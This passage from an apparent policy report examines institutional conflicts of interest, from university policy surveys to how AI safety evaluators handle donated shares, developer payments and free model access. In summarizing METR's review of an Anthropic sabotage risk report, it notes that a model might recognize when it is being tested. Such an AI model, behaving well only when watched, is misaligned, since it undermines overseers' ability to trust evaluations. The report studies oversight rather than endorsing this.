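The officer could also add the disclosure statement after the authors finish the text, so that a holding they don't know about can't affect that report. This works only once for each company, because the authors learn of the holding when the report is published. The officer must also check the holdings before the project starts, since a conflict serious enough to stop the project or require a sale should not be discovered on the day of publication.

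If an organization publishes dated lists of its large holdings every quarter, outsiders can compare them with its reports and see whether it sold shares shortly before criticizing a company, or owned a competitor that stood to gain. Tax returns and statements in reports are less useful for this.

### A model statement

The hypothetical nonprofit that spends $10 million a year and owns $30 million of a developer's shares could print this on the first page of its report, with the real names and dates:

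> On March 1, the Institute owned shares in Developer A worth about $30 million, or three years of its spending. It received the shares as a gift in 2025 and would lose money if this report lowered their price. The authors knew about the shares, and an outside manager decides when to sell them. Dr. B, who has no financial ties to the Institute or Developer A, reviewed the findings before publication.

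The first sentence gives the amount in dollars and in years of spending, because $30 million means little to a reader who doesn't know the organization's size. It also gives the probable direction of the bias. Nobody has shown that this helps readers adjust, but the reviewers in the medical journal trial had no such guidance.

In the second sentence, the organization admits that the authors knew. If they didn't, it can say so, but it should not claim ignorance on behalf of people who could have read about the gift in the news. The statement should mention safeguards only if they operated for that report. Citing an outside reviewer who had the draft for only an afternoon, or whose objections the director could ignore without telling anyone, would give readers too much confidence.

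A statement that an organization "may have interests in companies it discusses" is misleading when the organization knows it owns $30 million of a company's shares, because it presents a fact as a possibility. Many organizations would prefer this vague wording, which never needs updating. It is suitable for small holdings that only an outside manager knows about.

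## How far universities adopted the guidance

No US law required universities to adopt the safeguards that the AAU and the AAMC recommended, and many did not. In the three main US counts, between 28 and 44 percent of institutions had a written policy on institutional conflicts of interest. Many more separated investment from research, partly because most universities had done so before the guidance appeared.

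### The survey of medical schools

Susan Ehringhaus of the AAMC, Eric Campbell of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues ran the first national survey and published it in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2008. They sent questions to the deans of 125 US medical schools between February and December 2006, and 86 replied (Fabbri, Hone and colleagues, *Conflict of Interest Policies at Medical Schools and Teaching Hospitals*, 2021).

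Of the medical schools that answered, 38 percent had a policy covering the institution's own financial interests, 37 percent were working on one, and 25 percent had none, according to KFF Health News' *38% of U.S. Medical Schools Have Policies To Prevent Conflicts of Interest*. The article quotes Campbell as "a little surprised" at how slowly schools were moving.

The true share of schools with a policy was probably lower than the survey found. If none of the 39 schools that did not respond had a policy, only about a quarter of all 125 did. Deans also answered for their schools, and they had some reason to describe them favorably to a survey team that included a lawyer from their own association.

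Many of the existing policies were incomplete. The Institute of Medicine reported that 90 percent of them covered shares in unlisted companies, 80 percent covered royalties, 77 percent covered shares in listed companies and 73 percent covered substantial gifts from a research sponsor. So at nearly a quarter of the schools with a policy, the university could own a large block of a listed sponsor's shares without the policy applying.

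Organizational separation was far more common than written policy. Among the schools that responded, 94 percent separated responsibility for research from investment management, but only 61 percent separated it from technology transfer. GAO had found the same pattern in 2001 at the five universities it examined. Many schools also had no written procedure for handling conflicts that arose despite the separation.

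Grant's *Conflict policies raise data challenges* quotes David Korn of the AAMC as saying that institutions "are struggling with determining how best to deal with" these conflicts. Part of the difficulty is practical, because a policy on individuals can begin with a form that each professor fills in, but no one person can fill in the form for a university. The Institute of Medicine pointed out that an academic medical center might have to question the technology transfer office, the investment office, the departments that receive gifts and the offices that buy medical equipment.

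### The Inspector General's review

The Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), who audits the department's programs, published a broader review in 2011, which Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG* (2011) summarizes. The auditors asked a stratified random sample of 250 institutions with grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) about financial interests related to grants awarded in fiscal year 2008. They received 156 replies.

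Of the 156 institutions that replied, 69 (44 percent) had a written policy on institutional conflicts of interest. Among those with a policy, 59 had defined such a conflict in writing, 53 had a process for deciding whether an interest created one, and 40, or about a quarter of all respondents, had a committee to review conflicts.

In answer to a related question, a similar number of institutions (70) reported having policies on financial interests, as distinct from conflicts. Some of those policies covered only the interests of officials and employees, so they would not have applied to shares the institution itself owned.

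Eighteen institutions identified a total of at least 38 conflicts. Fifteen of the 18 were among the 69 institutions with policies, and three were among the 87 without. If the institutions without policies had identified conflicts at the same rate as those with policies, about 19 of them would have done so.

This difference has two plausible explanations. An institution with a definition and a committee is more likely to notice a conflict. But an institution that owns shares in many start-ups also has more reason to write a policy, so institutions with policies may have more conflicts to find. The auditors' figures can't separate these explanations, but the first probably has some effect, because an institution that has never defined a conflict has little basis for reporting one.

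The most common conflict was equity in an unlisted company. Institutions most often responded with disclosure, although the two associations had warned in 2008 that disclosure alone is very rarely adequate. Of the 70 institutions with policies on financial interests, 62 said they had used recommendations from guidance that HHS issued in 2004. They most often adopted its advice to set up a committee or name someone to handle conflicts, and least often its suggestion that an independent organization hold or administer the institution's interest. Universities were hiring outside managers for their endowments in these years for financial reasons, but few seem to have done the same for the shares most closely tied to their own research.

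### Policies that outsiders can find

In a 2016 study in *Academic Medicine*, David Resnik and colleagues looked at the 100 US academic institutions with the most research funding and, as of 2014, found policies on institutional conflicts at 28 of them. McCoy, Ward and colleagues add in *Managing institutional conflicts* (2024) that only 15 percent had set up the separate committee that the AAMC recommended.

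Canadian institutions did somewhat better in an earlier count. Paula Rochon and colleagues collected policies from websites and research officials in 2005 and 2006 and found that 41 of 74 medical schools, teaching hospitals and parent universities had a policy on institutional conflicts.

| Study | Institutions counted | Evidence | Share with a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rochon and colleagues, 2005–2006 | 74 Canadian medical schools, hospitals and universities | Policies the researchers collected | 55% |
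| Ehringhaus and colleagues, 2006 | 86 US medical schools | Deans' answers | 38% |
| Inspector General, published 2011 | 156 NIH grantees | Institutions' answers | 44% |
| Resnik and colleagues, 2014 | 100 US institutions with the most research funding | Publicly available policies | 28% |

Each study counted different institutions and used a different method, so these figures don't show that adoption rose and then fell. Asking an institution whether it has a policy usually produces a higher number than looking for the policy. Fabbri and colleagues describe a 2016 study that used both methods to check 20 US universities for rules that apply to individuals. In the survey, 90 percent said they had rules on consulting, on industry-funded speaking and on continuing medical education. The researchers found such rules on the websites of 75, 75 and 65 percent, respectively. A gap of that size could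 explain most of the difference between the Inspector General's 44 percent and Resnik's 28 percent, although 20 universities is a small sample.

Adoption in Europe appears even lower. Haarmann and colleagues cite surveys from 2018 and 2019 in which European conflict policies did not address institutional conflicts, which matches what *Conflicted and confused?* reported about leading British universities.

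There is little newer evidence. Haarmann and colleagues' review, published in September 2026, still relied on the 2014 count for the United States. *Changes in U.S. medical school conflict of interest policies* (Bhat, Shenoy and colleagues, 2026) compared the policies of 30 highly ranked schools in 2014 and 2023. The average score fell from 32.7 to 31.7, a difference that could be due to chance. But the study used an American Medical Student Association scorecard that grades matters such as gifts, meals and consulting. Fabbri and colleagues had already criticized the scorecard for leaving out institutional conflicts, an omission that means a school could earn full marks while holding a large stake in a company whose drug it was testing.

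In the same study, Bhat and colleagues found from public records of industry payments for 2023 that 20 of the 120 deans they checked had accepted money from industry, 14 of them more than $5,000. They did not examine whether any dean oversaw research on the paying company's products, which would make the payment an institutional conflict under the AAMC's definition.

### Why adoption stayed voluntary

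The Institute of Medicine tried to change this in 2009 with two recommendations. It asked the governing board of every institution engaged in medical research to set up its own standing committee on institutional conflicts. No member should have a relevant conflict, and at least one should come from outside the institution and have relevant expertise. The committee would report to the full board every year, and the institution would publish the report with confidential details removed.

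The Institute of Medicine placed responsibility higher up than the associations had. The AAMC's committee could consist largely of senior staff and faculty, but the Institute wanted trustees in charge because they are further from the daily pressure to bring in money and can see financial information that some senior officials can't. It expected the trustees to leave routine work to a staff committee. Publication was meant to keep the trustees diligent, since a conflict they had missed could later embarrass them in public.

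The Institute of Medicine's second recommendation was that NIH write binding rules. Institutions with federal health research grants would have to report the institutional conflicts they identified and the steps they had taken to eliminate or manage them. The Institute did not want highly prescriptive rules because so little was known about which policies worked.

Congress had arguably already asked for rules on institutional conflicts of interest. According to Policy & Medicine, section 493A of the Public Health Service Act directed the health department to protect the research it funds from bias caused by institutions' conflicts as well as researchers'. The department's 1995 regulations covered only researchers. When it proposed stricter regulations in May 2010, it again left institutions out, and NIH said the question needed further consideration. The Inspector General urged NIH to include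 institutions in the final version.

NIH did not require universities to adopt policies on their own investments. The final rule (HHS 2011) covers investigators' conflicts. It took effect in September 2011, and institutions had to comply by August 24, 2012. Its wording can mislead because it requires each institution to publish its "institutional" conflict policy, meaning its policy on researchers' conflicts, not on its own investments. The federal threshold for a researcher's significant interest is now generally $5,000, half the earlier figure, but the rule does not apply to a university's shares in the same company, even if they are worth $5 million.

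McCoy and colleagues noted in 2024 that the federal rules still did not address institutional conflicts. On April 3 of that year, the HHS Office of Inspector General closed its recommendation that NIH regulate them. *Institutional Conflicts of Interest at NIH Grantees* lists the recommendation as "Closed Unimplemented."

Policy & Medicine opposed strict regulation, arguing that too many requirements could drive institutions out of medical product research and send that research abroad. That worry is fair for a rule that forbids research, but the Institute of Medicine's proposal mainly required reporting. Most of the work would have fallen to the offices that had to find out what the institution owned, and a university has to do that work anyway if it wants to manage its conflicts.

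Making the guidance binding would not have guaranteed compliance. A 2011 federal rule required institutions to post their conflict-of-interest policies for researchers online, but the HHS Office of Inspector General found that 1,013 of the 1,875 institutions with NIH funding in fiscal year 2018 had not done so.

Accreditors require institutional conflict-of-interest policies, which federal regulators don't. The Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs (AAHRPP), a private nonprofit founded in 2001, evaluates organizations that do research on people. To earn accreditation, an organization must have and follow written policies for identifying its own financial conflicts and for managing, minimizing or eliminating those that could influence the research or the protection of participants.

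This pressure is limited because accreditation is voluntary and the standard covers only research with human subjects. The standard also lets each organization set its own thresholds and decide who sits on its committee. The 28 percent figure may be somewhat low, because an accredited university might put the required rules in its manual for human-subjects research, where someone searching for a separate policy on institutional conflicts could miss them.

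Publicity has also led universities to change their policies when regulators did not. Fabbri and colleagues report that the medical students' association began publishing its scorecard annually in 2007, and that the media attention influenced policies at several US schools. A similar ranking in France in 2017 led the national conference of medical deans to publish a code of ethics. Nobody has published a comparable ranking of how universities handle their own shareholdings, and Cigarroa (2018) was still arguing that policies for individual researchers were "no longer enough."

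### What the written policies cover

Policies differed widely among the universities that had them. Slaughter, Feldman and Thomas (2009) analyzed the policies of 60 research universities in the AAU. According to McCoy and colleagues' summary, these policies varied considerably in which activities they prohibited, how they required people to disclose interests, and what tools they offered for managing conflicts. Institutions in the Inspector General's review defined a financial interest in anywhere from one to eight ways, with an average of five.

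The policies differ most in which research they cover. Stanford's covers only research on people, as the AAMC's 2002 guidance did. The University of Minnesota's is much broader and covers research, teaching, outreach and other activities that the university's financial relationships could compromise. Washington University reviews all kinds of research but applies its presumption only to research on people. Columbia University's *Conflict of Interest in Research* describes policies on individual and institutional conflicts that are meant to protect the integrity of research and the academic mission as well as participants.

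Minnesota's broad scope suits an organization that studies companies because it doesn't depend on whether a study involves human volunteers, but it gives reviewers far more to examine. A university that applies the AAMC's triggers can start from a list of clinical trials, while one with a broad definition needs a way to choose which of thousands of projects and contracts to review.

Universities usually treat endowment holdings more lightly than shares from licensing. Washington University and Stanford both rely on separation for most endowment holdings, and keep case-by-case review mainly for holdings that someone at the university chose or negotiated.

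Policies also differ in what can justify going ahead with conflicted research. The Institute of Medicine lists the factors in the University of Rochester's 2006 policy, which makes the case for taking part in a study on people stronger if:

- several institutions carry out the work
- the university has a fairly passive role, such as gathering data
- it supervises only a small number of the participants
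- participants would be more likely to suffer harm if the university were not a site
- its investigators or resources are essential and hard to find elsewhere

The first three factors limit the university's power to change the result, so they are more useful than a general instruction to look for compelling circumstances. A university that enrolls 20 of a trial's 1,000 patients and sends the data to someone else can do little to raise the value of its shares. The last two factors concern whether the university's involvement is needed, which doesn't reduce the bias. They can even indicate a greater risk of bias, because few others can check the work of an investigator whom nobody can replace.

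### How the policies work in practice

Even when a university has a policy, the people who apply it may never learn what the university owns. McCoy and colleagues studied this problem by inviting 43 senior administrators to telephone interviews and interviewing 25 of them between February and May 2021. All 25 were responsible for research integrity or conflicts of interest at institutions among the top 75 in US research funding.

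The administrators talked more about getting information from the technology transfer office than about improving their policies. Staff there want to sign licenses and start companies, and several interviewees thought those staff saw them as an obstacle. One said the conflict office used to learn of an interest only after the university had booked a clinical trial and the investigator was already working on it. Changing the study or the investigator's role was still possible then, but more cumbersome, and it delayed the research. Another was satisfied with the reports that did arrive but added, "I don't know what information I'm not getting."

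In their 2008 model policy, the AAU and AAMC recommended that technology transfer offices report to conflict offices at least quarterly. If a university signs a license in return for shares on January 2 and its next quarterly report is due on March 31, the licensee could arrange a trial at the university's hospital in February without anyone on the conflict committee knowing about the shares. One administrator who worked from a quarterly list worried that a late or incomplete list would leave companies out of the conflict system altogether.

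Some universities had better methods. At one, the conflict committee had to approve the creation of any start-up that would license the university's technology, so it learned at the outset who would hold shares. Another had a database that both offices could use, which the conflict office searched monthly in case someone had forgotten to report a license. The associations had recommended shared databases in 2008, but McCoy and colleagues concluded that many institutions still lacked them.

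One interviewee admitted that other universities had stronger policies but thought that good communication made up for some of the gaps. If that is right, counting policies can underrate a university as well as overrate it. However, the researchers interviewed administrators but not technology transfer officers, and administrators may blame another office for problems in their own. The interviews also dealt with licensing, so they don't show whether conflict offices learn about endowment holdings or donated shares.

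### Whether the policies protected research

No study has measured whether policies on institutional conflicts make research less biased. The Institute of Medicine found no systematic research on their effects in 2009. Fabbri and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2020 for studies of any conflict-of-interest policy at medical schools and teaching hospitals. They screened 8,657 records and included 22 studies, none of which measured the effect on research or on the quality of teaching. In 2026, Haarmann and colleagues wrote that there was still limited evidence on how well the recommended safeguards work.

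Universities often lack information about their own conflict-of-interest policies. In *A new survey to evaluate conflict of interest policies*, Hams, Wilkinson and colleagues (2017) developed a questionnaire for academic medical centers because the centers might know little about what their policies achieved. There is also no good evidence of how much harm the lack of policies caused. When the 2006 survey came out, *Scientific American* reported that no data existed on whether the lack of oversight was damaging research, and that it was unclear whether schools with policies enforced them.

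Conflict-of-interest rules seem to change behavior in a related field, drug prescribing. Fabbri and colleagues cite studies in which policies restricting drug companies' promotion were associated with less prescribing of newly approved psychiatric drugs and heavily marketed antidepressants. Those policies limit specific contacts, such as gifts and sales visits, and researchers can count prescriptions. A policy on institutional shareholdings applies to decisions that leave much less evidence, including decisions not to start a study, so the prescribing results offer only modest support for it.

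The small number of known cases is another obstacle. The Inspector General's auditors learned of about 38 conflicts at 18 institutions. Even a researcher with full access to them would be comparing a few dozen projects that differed in field, size of holding, and safeguards, and could easily miss a large effect.

A better study might compare universities' trials of products from firms in which they own shares with independent trials of the same products. If the universities' results were more favorable, and the difference was smaller at universities with strong policies, that would be fairly good evidence that the policies helped. Researchers would need dated records of what each university owned during its trials, and universities rarely publish them.

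## What AI safety organizations have adopted

Several AI safety organizations have published rules on payments from AI developers, gifts from developers' employees, and shares their staff own. The published rules of four such organizations contain nothing specific about shares the organization itself owns, although that was the main subject of the university guidance.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures what advanced AI systems can do on their own and reviews developers' claims about risk. Apollo Research also evaluates developers' models, and described part of its internal policy in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, summarizes its rules online in its *Conflict of Interest Policy*. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that also does paid consulting for developers,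 explains its consulting rules in *We are committed to transparency*.

| Organization and date | Shares the organization owns | Shares staff own | Gifts from developers' employees | Payments from developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR (undated, current in 2026) | No specific rule found; a general promise to disclose unmitigated conflicts | No specific rule found; the same general promise | Refuses them | Accepts no funding, but uses free model access |
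| Apollo Research (November 2025) | No published rule found | Recusal from evaluating that company | No published rule found | Charges market value; accepts no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates |
| Coefficient Giving (undated) | No published rule found | No trading in companies on a restricted list; grant investigators update their disclosures at least yearly | No published rule found | No published rule found |
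| FAR.AI (undated) | No published rule found | No published rule found | No published rule found | Charges market rates where practical; at most 10% of annual revenue |

The organizations may have stricter rules than the table shows. Apollo and Coefficient Giving have published only parts or summaries of internal policies, and METR has a longer policy than the short statement on its website.

### If one of them received a block of shares

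Suppose a former employee of an AI developer offers each of these organizations $30 million of the developer's shares.

METR refuses gifts from developers' employees, but as worded, that rule would not cover this donor, who has left the company. METR is also committed more generally to "mitigating conflicts of interest where possible" and to disclosing any unmitigated conflicts in its reports on companies, and this commitment would apply. It is the only one of the four published policies that clearly covers an organization's own holdings. It would still let METR keep the shares and disclose them, but the university associations thought disclosure alone was very rarely enough.

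METR might never hold donated shares. *Why donate?* recommends giving stock through Every.org, a donation platform that passes gifts on to METR in unrestricted batches. METR presumably receives money this way while the platform handles the shares, which would prevent the conflict more reliably than a disclosure rule. But METR only recommends this route, and an ordinary donation platform may be unable to accept shares in an unlisted company that restricts transfers.

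Apollo Research does not accept "investments from organizations" that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. This rule prevents those developers from buying shares in Apollo, but it doesn't prevent Apollo from owning shares in them. Apollo also recuses any individual with a financial interest in the company under evaluation. If Apollo itself owned the shares, recusal would work no better than it does at a university, because the rule would exclude either everyone at Apollo or no one, depending on whether Apollo's shares counted as a financial interest of each employee.

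Coefficient Giving defines a conflict of interest as a conflict between an individual's private interests and official responsibilities. Shares the organization owns are not any individual's private interest, so a grant investigator would have no reason to list them in the yearly disclosure. This omission matters because a grantmaker decides which researchers can afford to study a company. The grantmaker could protect its shares by rejecting a proposal, and the public would never learn that the study had been proposed.

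The $30 million would not count toward FAR.AI's 10 percent limit either, because the limit covers revenue from for-profit AI developers and from charities acting on their behalf, not gifts from private individuals. Even if the developer donated the shares itself, the limit would apply to income in one year, not the shares' later value. A nonprofit with $10 million of annual revenue could accept $1 million of shares within such a limit and still own them when they were worth $20 million.

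### Shares that staff own

The published rules on staff finances are closer to what universities require of individual researchers. At Coefficient Giving, each grant investigator keeps a list of financial interests and close relationships that could affect a grant. The list includes relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and the investigator updates it at least once a year. The legal team recommends how to handle any conflict, such as by telling the other people who approve the grant, adding an independent reviewer, or removing the investigator. The investigator must make sure that the manager and other approvers know about the conflict when work on the grant begins.

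Coefficient Giving also bars all staff from trading in companies on its restricted list and from using important nonpublic information to trade in any company. The rules cover individual stocks and bets on prediction markets, but not index funds or mutual funds.

A ban on trading does more to protect confidential information than to prevent biased judgment. Someone who bought a developer's shares before joining would still own them and gain if the developer did well. Selling the shares is the best way to end the conflict, but a strict ban would prevent that if Coefficient Giving added the developer to the list later. The internal policy may make an exception for such sales, but the public summary doesn't mention one.

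Apollo's recusal rule addresses biased judgment more directly, although Apollo has not published a definition of "financial interest" or a threshold for it. The rule bars people only from evaluating the company in which they have an interest, so an employee with shares in one developer could still evaluate its closest rival. Washington University's policy on officials closes this gap by also covering competitors.

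Selling shares can be difficult even for someone who wants to. Beth Barnes, METR's founder and a former OpenAI employee, wrote in an online comment that she had sold all her OpenAI shares the previous year to reduce any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. She would have sold sooner, but OpenAI only occasionally let shareholders sell. It also did not let her donate the shares, give them to another employee, or put them in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose donor recommends where the money goes.

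In September 2021, while she was waiting to sell, Barnes made a legally binding pledge to donate 80 percent of any OpenAI equity. Such a pledge greatly reduces the owner's personal gain, since she keeps only $200,000 if the shares rise by $1 million. It doesn't remove the conflict, because she may care a great deal about the charities that will receive the other $800,000.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, may not directly hold company stock, according to Fortune's October 2026 coverage of Anthropic's filing to go public. For the trustees' own finances, this is stronger than recusal, because a trustee can't step aside from every decision that affects the share price. As reported, the rule could still allow a trustee to hold a stake through an investment fund. It also would not cover a trustee who runs a nonprofit that owns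 Anthropic shares or hopes to receive some.

### METR's change on gifts from employees

METR used to accept some gifts from people who worked at the companies it studies. In a fundraising post titled *FYI*, apparently from 2025, METR said it was open to donations from individual employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as employees' gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR listed these gifts as an example of its "conflicting incentives".

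METR needed researchers who might otherwise work for AI developers, and it said fundraising partly limited its recruiting because those companies were offering such high pay. Employees of AI companies are wealthy and often care about AI safety, so refusing their gifts can mean giving up a lot of money.

The old limit allowed heavy dependence on donations from developers' employees. An organization with $20 million of income could have taken $9.9 million from them, and losing that money would have forced large cuts. Excluding senior decision-makers reduced the risk that a donor could punish METR by withholding access to a model, but it did less to reduce dependence on ordinary employees as a group.

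METR now refuses donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The phrase "at the direction of" covers gifts made through donor-advised funds, which many wealthy people use. The fund is legally the donor, but the employee chooses the recipient. METR's donation pages do not give a date or reason for the change.

The new rule is much easier to check than a 50 percent limit, since nobody has to add up the gifts or decide who counts as senior. It still doesn't cover some people with large interests in a developer. A former employee may own more shares than any current employee, and an early investor may own even more. An employee could also give to an independent foundation whose board later decided to support METR, and it isn't clear that METR would consider this a gift at the employee's direction.

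### Funders who own shares in AI developers

METR's support from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, shows why funders' investments matter. Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* lists him as the source of a $548,000 grant to METR in 2025, including matching funds, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR names that fund's recommendations among its sources of support.

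A cash grant creates a weaker conflict than owning shares. METR would benefit only indirectly from a rise in Anthropic's share price, because a donor whose investments do well can give more the next year. METR also has many other donors. But the reason for refusing $5,000 from a junior engineer at Anthropic applies at least as much to a large gift from an investor with a big stake in the company.

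Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes an index grading the safety practices of AI developers, including Anthropic. Because officials' interests also count, the institute could have an institutional conflict even if it owned no shares. The seriousness of the conflict would depend on what Tallinn still owned and how much authority Tallinn had over the index. A panel of outside experts assigns the grades, which is a safeguard, but the institute chooses the panel and the questions.

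Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, has been Coefficient Giving's main funder. Moskovitz and the nonprofit Center for Emerging Risk Research both invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round, though this doesn't show what they own now. A limit of Coefficient Giving's published policy is that it covers the people who recommend grants but not the people whose money they give away. Even a grant investigator with no shares may know that the main funder has a stake in the company that a proposed project would criticize.

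The OpenAI Foundation has by far the largest known holding of any of these bodies. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the foundation received about 26 percent of the company, a stake then valued at about $130 billion. At that value, a 20 percent fall in the share price would cost the foundation about $26 billion.

The university safeguards fit the OpenAI Foundation badly because they assume that an institution could sell its shares, or hand them to an outside manager, without changing its purpose. The foundation is supposed to control OpenAI, so it can't remain ignorant of its main asset or give its role to an outside manager. Its conflict also extends to the organizations it funds. If a research group that gets half its budget from the foundation finds a serious fault in an OpenAI model, the finding could reduce the wealth of the group's largest funder. A list of the group's holdings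 would not reveal this conflict, because the group would own no shares.

More nonprofits may soon have to decide how to handle such gifts. According to the same Fortune coverage, Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and they can do so without losing control of the company. A charity that received these shares would have a large financial interest in Anthropic but very little influence over it. Under its current rule, METR would have to refuse a gift from a co-founder who still worked at the company. The other three organizations have published no rule on such gifts.

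### Payments and free access

Evaluators disagree about whether developers should pay them. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and believes independent funding helps keep its research accurate. Apollo Research generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price, because it wants evaluation to become an established industry that pays evaluators fairly. FAR.AI charges developers so that its donors don't subsidize private companies.

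Evaluators have some reason to charge the companies whose products they test. If a nonprofit spends $500,000 of donors' money testing a product for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, the company gets a valuable service for free, and the donors might have preferred to fund research that no company would buy. However, a paid evaluator has to think about the next contract. Apollo prevents the most obvious abuse by refusing work where its fee depends on the result, but a developer that dislikes the result can still pay in full and hire someone else next year.

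FAR.AI limits this risk by capping how much money it takes from developers. Under its rule, a nonprofit with $20 million of revenue could take at most $2 million from all developers combined, and could probably survive losing all of it. FAR.AI also promises to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from consulting for developers and to identify the publications that draw on paid work. Apollo has not published a similar limit, so outsiders can't tell from its norms how much it depends on any one client.

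FAR.AI has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish, and it will not withhold a finding to spare a company competitive harm. But it may sign confidentiality agreements, which often prevent it from commenting on tests of unreleased models. It refuses any agreement that would stop it from commenting freely on publicly available models.

Epoch AI, a research group that runs AI benchmarks, received funding from OpenAI for its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath under a contract that restricted disclosure. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems. Epoch made the funding public only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model's score on the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about the funding. Although no shares were involved, the late disclosure led people to question a benchmark that might have faced little criticism if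 Epoch had named its funder from the beginning.

METR refuses money from developers but accepts what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models, for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. If free use saved a nonprofit $2 million a year, that would pay for about 13 researchers at $150,000 each. METR has been open about this benefit, and in an earlier fundraising post it listed free access and employees' gifts as sources of conflicting incentives.

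METR could pay to use models that are already on sale, but only the developer can grant access to an unreleased model. An evaluator with no shares and no paying clients could therefore still lose that access by annoying the developer.

Barnes thought this kind of pressure mattered a great deal. In the same comment, she listed the forces she thought most discouraged researchers and employees from criticizing developers over safety: confidentiality agreements, developers' informal power to make working with them harder, and researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts. She did not include shareholdings. Her list comes from one person's experience, and the people she had in mind mostly owned much less than $30 million of shares, but it is still a good reason to doubt that selling shares would make an evaluator fully independent.

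*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes instead that frontier AI companies fund evaluators through a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start. A pooled fund would make it harder for one developer to punish an evaluator. It would give evaluators less protection when their findings hurt all the developers, such as evidence that a safety method they all use does not work, especially if an industry body had a say in who received grants.

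### METR's confidentiality levels

METR has one internal safeguard that resembles part of a firewall. According to its description of its confidentiality and security measures as of February 17, 2026, METR sorts sensitive information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". The policy covers access to unreleased models, relationships with developers, policy work and funding.

METR's strictest confidentiality rules apply to unreleased models. Each one gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can generate or see the model's answers. Documents and chat channels have their confidentiality level as a prefix, so staff don't have to remember it. New employees also practice answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

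METR built this system mainly to prevent leaks. It also covers funding, so METR could use it to keep researchers from learning about a particular donor or gift, but METR has not described doing so and names many of its donors publicly. The system is more useful for preventing trades based on unfinished evaluations, because if METR owned shares, the person managing them would normally have no access to those evaluations. The published excerpts warn staff against forecasting on public prediction markets about subjects on which they may have inside knowledge, but do not mention trading shares, where the same knowledge could be worth far more.

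METR's experience also suggests that a small organization could keep unpublished findings away from its finance staff. METR has a few dozen employees and restricts information with codenames, access controls and training. It also logs slips and near-misses, so it evidently doesn't expect people to follow the rules perfectly. A research nonprofit that wanted a firewall could copy much of this system, although it would take time and make ordinary conversations more awkward.

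### METR's disclosures in two reviews of Anthropic

METR promises to disclose unmitigated conflicts in its reports on companies. Two 2026 reviews of Anthropic's assessments of its model Claude Opus 4.6 show how this works in practice.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of the model's own misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It also found significant weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning. For example, METR thought the model might recognize when it was being tested, which would make good behavior in those tests less reassuring.

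METR was more critical in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that the model could not automate research. On the most important question, the lowest probability employees could choose was "<50% chance", which covered everything from 0 to just under 50 percent. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence but judged that the report did not adequately support it.

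METR describes how it worked with Anthropic in an appendix to each review, but neither appendix mentions any financial tie, not even the free tokens that METR discloses on its website. METR may still have kept its promise, which covers only unmitigated conflicts, because it may think that its other safeguards deal with the tokens. But a reader of either review can't tell whether METR had no conflicts, had some and managed them, or didn't regard free tokens as a conflict.

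Both appendices disclose that Anthropic reviewed each text before publication under a confidentiality agreement and had a general right to veto it. METR rephrased one minor point in the first review to reveal less about Anthropic's training methods, and made no redactions in the second. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

Anthropic let METR publish serious criticism, so it did not use the veto to block every unwelcome finding. It also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if the review had never appeared. But the veto could still affect the wording of a draft, because METR's staff knew while writing that Anthropic could stop publication. A nonprofit that owned $30 million of Anthropic's shares and worked under the same agreement would have two reasons to be careful, the shares and the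 veto, and readers could not separate their effects.

### Standards for AI evaluators

Existing common standards for evaluators concentrate on how to run tests, though such standards could also require every evaluator to disclose its shareholdings. METR's *Careers* says METR contributed to two of them, STREAM and AEF-1, and describes both as standards for evaluation methodology.

Governments have also written guidance for outside evaluators. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for third-party evaluators who use existing tests that a computer can grade. The main parts cover the purpose of an evaluation, the choice of tests, and how to run them, but not who owns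 or funds the evaluator.

Good methods can still make a conflict less harmful, because they leave an evaluator with fewer hidden choices. One such choice is how much effort to put into getting the best performance out of a model, a process the network calls capability elicitation. Suppose a model solves 20 percent of a set of dangerous tasks with a simple prompt and 60 percent after a week of better prompting. An evaluator that owns the developer's shares could stop after the simple prompt, accurately report 20 percent, and make the model look much safer than it is.

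The network asks evaluators who refine a test in this way to record each change, why they made it and how it affected the results. Another expert could then see that an evaluator had tried only one prompt, and could ask why. The guide lets evaluators choose which tests to run, and the record would not show the ones they chose not to run.

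## What an AI safety nonprofit could adopt

Suppose the nonprofit from the earlier example, which spends $10 million a year studying AI developers, has thirty staff and a five-person board that includes its executive director. An engineer at one developer offers the nonprofit $30 million of that developer's shares. The board can refuse the shares, sell them immediately, move them to a separate body, keep them and stop assessing the developer, or keep them and tell its readers about the holding.

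Offers like this will probably become more common. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation program, and TechCrunch estimated that they had pledged about $23 billion of stock.

### Refusing the shares

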